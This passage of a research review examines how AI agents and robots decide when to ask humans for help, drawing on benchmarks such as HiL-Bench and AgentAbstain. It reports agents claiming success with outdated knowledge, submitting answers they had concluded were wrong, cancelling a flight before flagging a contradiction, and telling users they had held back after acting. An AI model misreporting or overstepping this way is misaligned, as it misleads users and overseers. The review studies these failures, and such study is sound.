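If the failure counter stays at four after the expert answers, one more failure triggers another question. If it returns to zero, the agent makes four more attempts before asking again, even if the advice was useless. The formula for repeated attempts in the section on deciding whether to ask gives a limit that depends on how likely the advice is to be right. If an attempt costs 10, a question costs 60, and each attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding when the approach can work at all, then advice that is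 80% likely to be right justifies three attempts, and advice that is 50% likely to be right justifies one. In both cases, one further attempt breaks even. So it makes sense to reset the counter but use a lower threshold when the advice is doubtful.

If the answer doesn't get the agent unstuck, its next question should be different. *Asking Before Acting* (2023) describes an agent that wrongly assumed a safe was locked. It asked how to open the safe, then whether there was a key or a code in the house, then whether a keychain held any clue about the code. The simulated human couldn't correct the assumption, and the agent stayed stuck. Comparing the wording of the questions wouldn't have revealed the mistaken assumption, because each question was new.

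A better follow-up reports the advice, what the agent did with it and what happened: "I dug down in the forest as you suggested, but the hole filled with water. Should I dig somewhere else?" To write this, the agent must keep a record of failed advice. Ly and colleagues' planner keeps only the original request and the latest failure, to save memory and time, so after two failures it could return to a suggestion that has already failed. Mimir, a robot system described in the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), records failed hypotheses along with its progress on the task.

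An agent can also wrongly conclude that the advice worked. HELPER handles this by asking the user at the end whether it missed anything and making a new plan from the reply. Two rounds of this feedback raised its success rate from 13.7% to 17.5%.

### Keeping answers for later tasks

An agent that doesn't store the answers it gets will ask the same person the same questions again. HELPER, an early example of an agent with a memory, stores each user request with the program that carried it out, and adds a new pair only when the user confirms that the task succeeded. For a new request, it finds the three stored requests closest in meaning and puts them, with their programs, in the planner's prompt.

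A user might explain once that "the Mary cleaning" means washing two plates and two cups in the sink, and afterwards need only give the name. Sarch and colleagues tested their agent, HELPER, on 40 requests of this kind, many with changes such as an extra slice of tomato in a sandwich, and it wrote the correct plan for 37. The test covered only planning. Carrying out the plans was much harder, largely because the agent often misjudged where objects were.

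HELPER can add to its memory but has no procedure for correcting entries that become wrong. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes PAHF, a system that can correct them. PAHF keeps short notes about each user and asks a question when an instruction is ambiguous and the notes don't resolve it. If the user objects to the result, PAHF rewrites the note. In the paper's example, Kate first asks for Coke, then explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy, and later switches from tea to coffee.

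The PAHF evaluation used household tasks and 40 simulated users, whose preferences changed partway through. The table shows success in tests without further feedback.

| What the agent could learn from | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no memory) | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Answers to its questions | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Corrections after mistakes | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

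The agent that learned only from its questions did worse than one with no memory. Its notes left nothing ambiguous, so it stopped asking when it needed new answers. In a separate shopping test, outdated notes were still better than none (56.0% against 27.0%), so they aren't always harmful. The simulated users always noticed mistakes and explained them, which a busy person may not do.

### When a stored answer goes out of date

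An agent that stores every answer as a plain fact can't tell which ones will stay true. "Stone needs a pickaxe" is true in every ordinary Minecraft world, "the forest is to the west" is true only in one place, and where the mugs are depends on who last emptied the dishwasher.

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, measured the damage with office agents. In some tasks, the user had explained a rule during an earlier task, for example that priority 4 was the highest, and the software had since silently reversed the scale. Agents succeeded in every run when the rule still held, in 63% of runs when they had never received it, and in 23% when it was out of date. Agents with outdated experience usually reported success anyway.

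Warning agents that the service had changed hardly helped, raising success from 46% to 50% when complete documentation was available. Instructing them to read back the stored result and correct any mismatch raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation, but took more than twice as many calls to the model. A robot looking for mugs can make this check with little extra work because it has to open the cupboard anyway, but it can't see whether Kate still prefers tea.

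Checking afterwards is too late if the action can't be undone. Suppose a person once told the robot that the blue bowl was safe in the microwave, and the family has since bought a blue metal one. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) treats each use of a memory as a choice between trusting it, verifying it and solving the problem from scratch. The robot should verify what it remembers about the bowl every time, but it probably doesn't need to do this for the drink.

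Deleting old answers also has a drawback, because the circumstances they applied to can return. In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, Wang and Srivastava (2026) simulated households in which one resident fell ill, recovered and fell ill again. During the illness, a glass might move from the kitchen to the bedroom. One memory method kept a plain list of the rooms where the robot had seen each object, and another had a language model rewrite a set of notes every night.

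On the first day of the first illness, the share of searches that began in the right room fell by 59 points with the list and 51 points with the notes. On the first day of the second illness, it fell by 31 points with the list and 48 points with the notes. The list still contained the bedroom, while the notes had lost most of what could have been learned from the first illness. This comparison covers only three households.

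The researchers told one version of the robot about the illness, and it correctly predicted where the resident's things would go. But in seven of eight runs, a later nightly update removed this explanation from its notes. A robot that stores an expert's answer should therefore keep the original words, with the date and circumstances, beside any summary it writes. Storage space is no obstacle, since the robot's complete record of sightings took less than 75 kilobytes a day.

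## Testing and training an agent's judgement about asking

A person asks each of two robots for "the cup" in a kitchen that has a red cup and a green one. The first robot picks up the green cup without asking and happens to be right. The second asks which cup the person wants, then brings the green one. A test that checks only which cup arrived gives both robots the same score, although the first was as likely to be wrong as right. Over many tasks the first robot would score lower, but the second would still score the same as a robot that asks five unnecessary questions before every task.

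A useful test therefore needs several measurements of the same agent.

| Measure | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Success when the agent can ask | Whether the person got what they wanted |
| Success with all information supplied | Whether the agent has the skill to do the task |
| Questions per task | How often it interrupts |
| Share of questions that were relevant | Whether the interruptions had a purpose |
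| Share of information gaps resolved | Whether it noticed what it didn't know |
| Human time | How long the expert spent reading and answering |

The two success rates are most informative together. If an agent succeeds on 40% of tasks when it has to ask for information and 45% when it has all the information, its main weakness is skill at the tasks. If the second figure is 90%, its main weakness is getting the information it needs.

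### HiL-Bench

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, measured all of these except human time. They took 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks from existing benchmarks, and specialists edited each task to create three to five information gaps, 1,131 in total.

| Kind of gap | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | The agent must count "quick pit stops", but has no definition of quick |
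| Ambiguous request | 36% | The agent must select "countries in the Middle East", a region with no agreed list |
| Contradiction | 22% | The request is for northern California schools but names southern ones |

An agent finds most of these gaps only by working on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 11% of the gaps in the database tasks when it had only the written description, and 61% when it could also explore the database.

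A language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, stands in for the human. It compares each question with a hidden list of gaps and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". This makes the test repeatable, but the stand-in is stricter than a person. It rejects broad questions that a helpful colleague would try to answer, and it gives at most one answer to a question that covers two gaps. It is also more reliable than a person, because its answers are always exact.

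Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if reference models passed it no more than 5% of the time without asking, and if at least one model did well when given all the information. An agent that never asks will therefore fail almost every task. This failure rate results from how they selected the tasks, so it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary work requires a question.

### Ask-F1

To score the questions themselves, Trinh and colleagues combine two shares. Precision is the number of relevant questions divided by the number asked. Recall is the number of gaps resolved divided by the number in the task. **Ask-F1** is their harmonic mean:

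Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The first row below is Trinh and colleagues' example, a task with five gaps. The other two rows add invented agents for comparison.

| Questions asked | Relevant | Gaps resolved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 4 of 5 | 8% | 80% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 100% | 20% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 4 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

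An ordinary average would give the first agent 44%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two shares, so an agent can't make up for 46 useless questions by finding most of the gaps.

The score ranks the agent that asked once above the one that asked 50 times, which is wrong if each question takes a second to answer and the gaps are serious. It also counts every gap equally, whether the agent failed to ask about a favourite drink or a metal bowl. And as Trinh and colleagues define the score, a relevant question still counts as relevant when the agent repeats it.

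### What the first models did

Each model had three attempts at each task, and passed if at least one succeeded.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
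| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| **Programming tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |

The paper's text and table differ slightly on the best results when models had to ask. The text gives 38% on database tasks and 12% on programming tasks, while the table gives 39.3% and 9.4%.

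The drop is steep partly because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. If it resolves each of four gaps independently with probability 0.61, it resolves all four in 14% of runs, and in at least one of three runs 36% of the time. That is close to Opus 4.6's result on the database tasks. So an agent can resolve most gaps and still fail most tasks. The same calculation gives far too low an estimate for GPT-5.4, which presumably resolved every gap in a few tasks and very few gaps in the others.

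All four models did worse on programming. Trinh and colleagues attribute this to the models guessing, since general engineering practice nearly always suggests a plausible default. A database question about "overcrowded" schools depends on a local definition, which makes the missing information easier to recognise.

### Noticing the problem and submitting anyway

Trinh and colleagues also used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failed runs by cause, and found that each company's models failed in a characteristic way.

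The two GPT models averaged between 1.0 and 1.8 questions per task, too few to resolve nearly four gaps, and mostly acted on wrong beliefs. In one database task, the documentation stated that a column called "economic_resilience" did not exist, but GPT-5.4 used it anyway to find places with "stable economic conditions".

Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but barely a third of them were relevant. Being able to ask a human changed how it failed. It usually ran a wrong query, whereas without a human it often explored the database and never ran the query the task needed.

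Claude Opus 4.6 explored far longer than the others, using two to five times as many tokens, and sometimes submitted an answer even after concluding that it couldn't do the task. Trinh and colleagues report that it did this in 45% of the database failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. That percentage comes from only 20 runs, in which it had nobody to ask. The more important result is that the rate was nearly as high, 8 of 20, in runs where it could ask someone. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini also submitted answers despite clear evidence that they were wrong, in 12 of 34 and 11 of 35 such runs.

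Detecting an impasse is not enough if the planner can ignore it. Wang and colleagues' Minecraft agent avoids this problem because its software forces a request for help once the failure count passes n_max, whatever the planner concludes.

### Newer models

Models have improved much since then. These are some of the scores on the benchmark's public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, in early December 2026.

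| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 |

The scores appear to be the percentage of all 300 tasks passed within three attempts, with margins of error of about four to six points. They aren't directly comparable with the paper's results, because Opus 4.6 scores only 24% on that measure in the paper. The best score on the leaderboard is now about twice that of Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.6 Sol scores below GPT-5.5, so progress hasn't been steady.

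An agent has to resolve nearly every gap to score this well, so the best models must now be asking about most of the information they lack. Pass rate doesn't show how selective they are, because a model can raise it by asking better questions or just more of them. Only precision distinguishes the two. Scale Labs also gives no full-information scores for the newer models, so some of the gain may come from better programming ability. Later models may also have seen some of the tasks in training, since 200 of the 300 are public.

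### Rewarding good questions

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning could improve the judgement of Qwen3 32B, an open model. Ask-F1 gives little guidance during training because it produces only one number at the end, so they split it into a reward for each question and a final reward for coverage.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| A question targets a gap | +0.3 |
| A question is irrelevant, or repeats one about a resolved gap | −0.1 |
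| The run ends | Share of the task's gaps that the model asked about |

In a task with five gaps, the careful agent from the earlier example asks four good questions and one bad one, and earns 4 × 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.9. The agent that asks 50 questions earns 1.2 − 4.6 + 0.8 = −2.6, and one that asks nothing earns 0. The agent gets no reward for completing the task.

Trinh and colleagues trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 programming tasks, then tested each on 30 unseen tasks of both kinds. Precision, recall and the pass rate rose on both kinds, though more on the kind the model had trained on. They conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve by itself, rather than learning tricks specific to databases or code.

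That may be right, but the experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Every task in training and testing had at least three gaps, so a model that learned only that something is always missing and it should ask would resolve more gaps in both domains. Its precision could also rise if it learned to write the narrow questions the stand-in accepts, since both domains used the same stand-in. Each domain also had 30 test tasks, so a single task changes the pass rate by more than three points.

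The size of the rewards encourages asking too. Suppose a question has probability p of hitting an unresolved gap in a task with five. A hit earns 0.3 for the question and another 0.2 for coverage, while a miss costs 0.1. Asking raises the expected reward if

0.5p > 0.1(1 − p),

which is true whenever p is above one in six. The model is better off asking a question that will probably waste the person's time. Trinh and colleagues made the reward lopsided on purpose, so that the model would try out many questions. But if it carries the habit into a workplace where most requests are complete, its users will get a stream of unnecessary questions.

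Changing the penalty alone wouldn't fully solve this, because the model never encounters a task it should complete without asking questions. Training should include such tasks. HiL-Bench already has a complete version of each task, used to measure success with full information. A trainer could mix these in and subtract reward for every question the model asks about them. The penalty could also reflect the burden of interruptions discussed earlier.

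### Testing both sides of the decision

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can tell when to go ahead and when to hold back. It introduces 263 pairs of tasks for agents that use software tools. In one version of each pair, the agent should act. The other version differs in a single detail that gives the agent a reason to stop, and it should then refuse or ask for clarification. In one pair, the agent has to confirm that a policy document is the approved version before writing a briefing from it. It should stop when the file is marked 2024 but the official register lists 2025.

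An agent scores only if it handles both versions correctly. One that always acts gets 0%, and so does one that always stops or asks. An agent that chooses at random averages at most 25%. AmbiK's pairs of clear and vague kitchen instructions follow the same principle.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did best among 17 models, scoring 59.5% and 59.4%. On average, models were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should stop. Only Opus 4.7 did better at stopping than at acting. A model's results on one kind of task didn't predict its results on the other, so a high success rate on ordinary tasks is poor evidence that an agent will stop when it should.

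Models handled 67% of pairs correctly when the reason to stop was a missing tool, but only 28% when it was conflicting evidence. When the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had already received the evidence from a tool.

Some agents stopped too late. In one task, a user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In 2.6% of runs where an agent should have stopped, it went ahead and then told the user that it had held back. Models held back about as often in tasks that involved changing something (63%) as in tasks that only required a report (62%).

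The models tested date from May 2026 or earlier, and HiL-Bench scores have risen sharply since then. Liu and colleagues count a refusal and a question as equally correct, so an agent could do well without ever asking for what it needs. Ask-F1 measures the quality of an agent's questions, whereas their pairs test only whether it stops at the right time.

### Robots that learn when to hand over control

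Robot researchers began training agents to judge when to ask for help before language-model planners were common. In *Ask4Help* (Singh, Weihs and colleagues, 2022), a small separate network takes the internal state of a simulated robot as input and selects whether the robot or an expert chooses the next action at each step. The robot's controller stays unchanged, which makes the method easy to add to an existing system.

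The network learned by reinforcement learning from three penalties. On a task that involved finding an object in a home, the penalty was 10 for a failure, 1 for the first request for help, and 0.01 for each step the expert took. The researchers penalised the first request because a person who has already been interrupted loses little by giving a second instruction. In one test the expert took 17 steps on average, which brings the total penalty for help to 1.17. At that level, asking for help is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by at least about 12 percentage points.

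| Task | Success alone | Success with help | Steps taken by the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an object | 52% | 86% | 13% |
| Putting a room back in order | 7% | 90% | 39% |

The robot clearly benefited from learning when to ask. To find the object more than 90% of the time, it needed the expert for 17% of its steps with the learned rule, compared with 41% when it asked at random. The result for tidying rooms is less impressive than it looks, because the expert succeeded 93% of the time when it did the whole task, so the robot mostly learned to hand the hard parts to the expert.

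A user can adjust how readily the robot asks for help. Singh and colleagues trained one network with failure penalties from 1 to 30, giving it the current penalty as an input. At 1, a request is penalized as much as a failure, so the robot has no reason to ask. At 30, asking is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by about four percentage points. Someone who doesn't mind questions during the day could lower the penalty at night without retraining the network.

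The expert in training was a program that always had access to the shortest path. When 11 people took its place, the robot found the object in 82% of 131 trials. Its success rate was 88% with the program's help and 56% alone. People sometimes ended the search when the object was in view but still too far away to count as found. Even when 80% of the expert's moves were random, the robot did slightly better than it did alone.

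The expert helps by steering the robot with a keyboard, so the robot never has to write a question or interpret an answer. The robot also learns nothing from the expert. Singh and colleagues warn that it may ask for help again from the same state, which would annoy users.

### Training a robot to ask which cup

In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to ask questions in words. In their Ask-to-Act task, the robot receives an instruction such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in a home with several cups. It has to search the home, work out which cups the instruction could refer to, and narrow them down with yes-or-no questions about appearance, location or size.

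At each step t, the robot's reward is

r_t = r₁·success + r₂·sub-goal + r₃·useful question − r₄·question over budget − r₅.

Each named event counts as 1 if it happens at that step and 0 otherwise, and r₅ is a small penalty for taking time. The hard part is judging whether a question is useful. If four cups stand on the same table, "Is it the red cup?" helps and "Is it on the table?" doesn't. The researchers had a language model, Llama 3, work this out in advance from the simulator's hidden data, including which cup the user wanted. It listed the sub-goals for each task and every efficient sequence of questions. The robot doesn't get the hidden data when it acts.

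They compared this reward with simpler ones and with other ways of building the agent. "New homes" had unfamiliar layouts, and "harder requests" also needed more questions than the training requests. The last column gives the number of questions asked in new homes relative to the minimum needed.

| Agent | Success in new homes | Success on harder requests | Questions asked / needed |
|---|---|---|---|
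| GPT-4o, using camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o, using text about what it has seen | 61.8% | 49.2% | 3.2 |
| Small model trained to imitate examples | 48.2% | 34.1% | 1.5 |
| Same model, rewarded for success only | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Same model, rewarded for success and sub-goals | 34.9% | 16.5% | 3.8 |
| Same model, full reward | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 |

The model rewarded only for success never succeeded and never asked anything, because it would have had to search, ask, pick up the right cup and deliver it, all by chance, before it earned its first reward. Rewarding sub-goals helped, but the robot still had to learn by itself that questions were useful. The reward for useful questions produced most of the improvement.

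Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained a version that could not ask questions. It did about as well as random choice, so the robot's success in the main experiment depended on the answers.

Even the best version asked 2.6 times as many questions as it needed. Allowing more questions before the penalty began raised both the success rate and the number of questions asked. As in HiL-Bench, every training task was ambiguous, so the budget limits how much the robot asks but doesn't teach it to ask nothing when there is only one cup.

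Training over several days of household life offers a way to include silence. In *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot helps the same person repeatedly and remembers earlier days, so a question that was useful on Monday may be needless by Thursday. He and colleagues score it with

utility = success rate / (1 + questions per step).

A version prompted with examples was accurate but asked more often than any other. One trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for asking, was also accurate and asked less. However, the formula fixes the trade-off between success and asking, so a robot that never asks and succeeds 45% of the time gets the same score as one that asks at every step and succeeds 90% of the time. That trade-off might be acceptable when the choice is between drinks, but hardly when a robot is about to heat a metal bowl.

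An agent may not need training to judge when to ask. The system in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much an answer would improve its next action, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks only if that still looks better than acting immediately. On the ADAPT benchmark, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked.

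### From code to kitchens

The measurements in HiL-Bench suit robots well, because testers who withhold facts from a robot know how many are missing and can count the ones it asks about. Its scores for coding agents are a weaker guide to how robots will perform, mainly because a coding agent receives its evidence as text. A robot has to see that there are two bowls before it can ask which one the person means. The Ask-to-Act results suggest how much can go wrong at that step. With worked examples and a complete text description of the home, GPT-4o succeeded 96% of the time. That fell to 62% when the text covered only what the robot had seen so far, and to 25% with camera images. The prompts weren't identical, and GPT-4o is an old model, but asking was evidently not its main difficulty.

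HiL-Bench also gives agents three attempts, but a robot putting a bowl in the microwave can't try three times and keep the best result. By the earlier estimate, Opus 4.6 would resolve all the gaps in a typical database task in only about one run in seven.

A low score is still a useful warning for a team choosing a robot's planner. A model that guesses when a written specification is incomplete will probably guess in a kitchen, where habit supplies a plausible default for almost everything. Yeke and colleagues' results with photographs support this, since models rarely held back when several objects fitted an instruction. A high score is much weaker evidence that the robot will ask when it should. Transfer between database and programming tasks doesn't settle whether it will, because both involve reading text and asking the same simulated human.

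It would be better to test the robot directly, with paired household tasks. In one version the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, and in the other it holds only the plastic bowl. The testers would count the robot's questions in both versions and time real people answering them. Of the studies in this section, only Ask4Help used real people as the expert, and it counted the moves they made instead of timing them.
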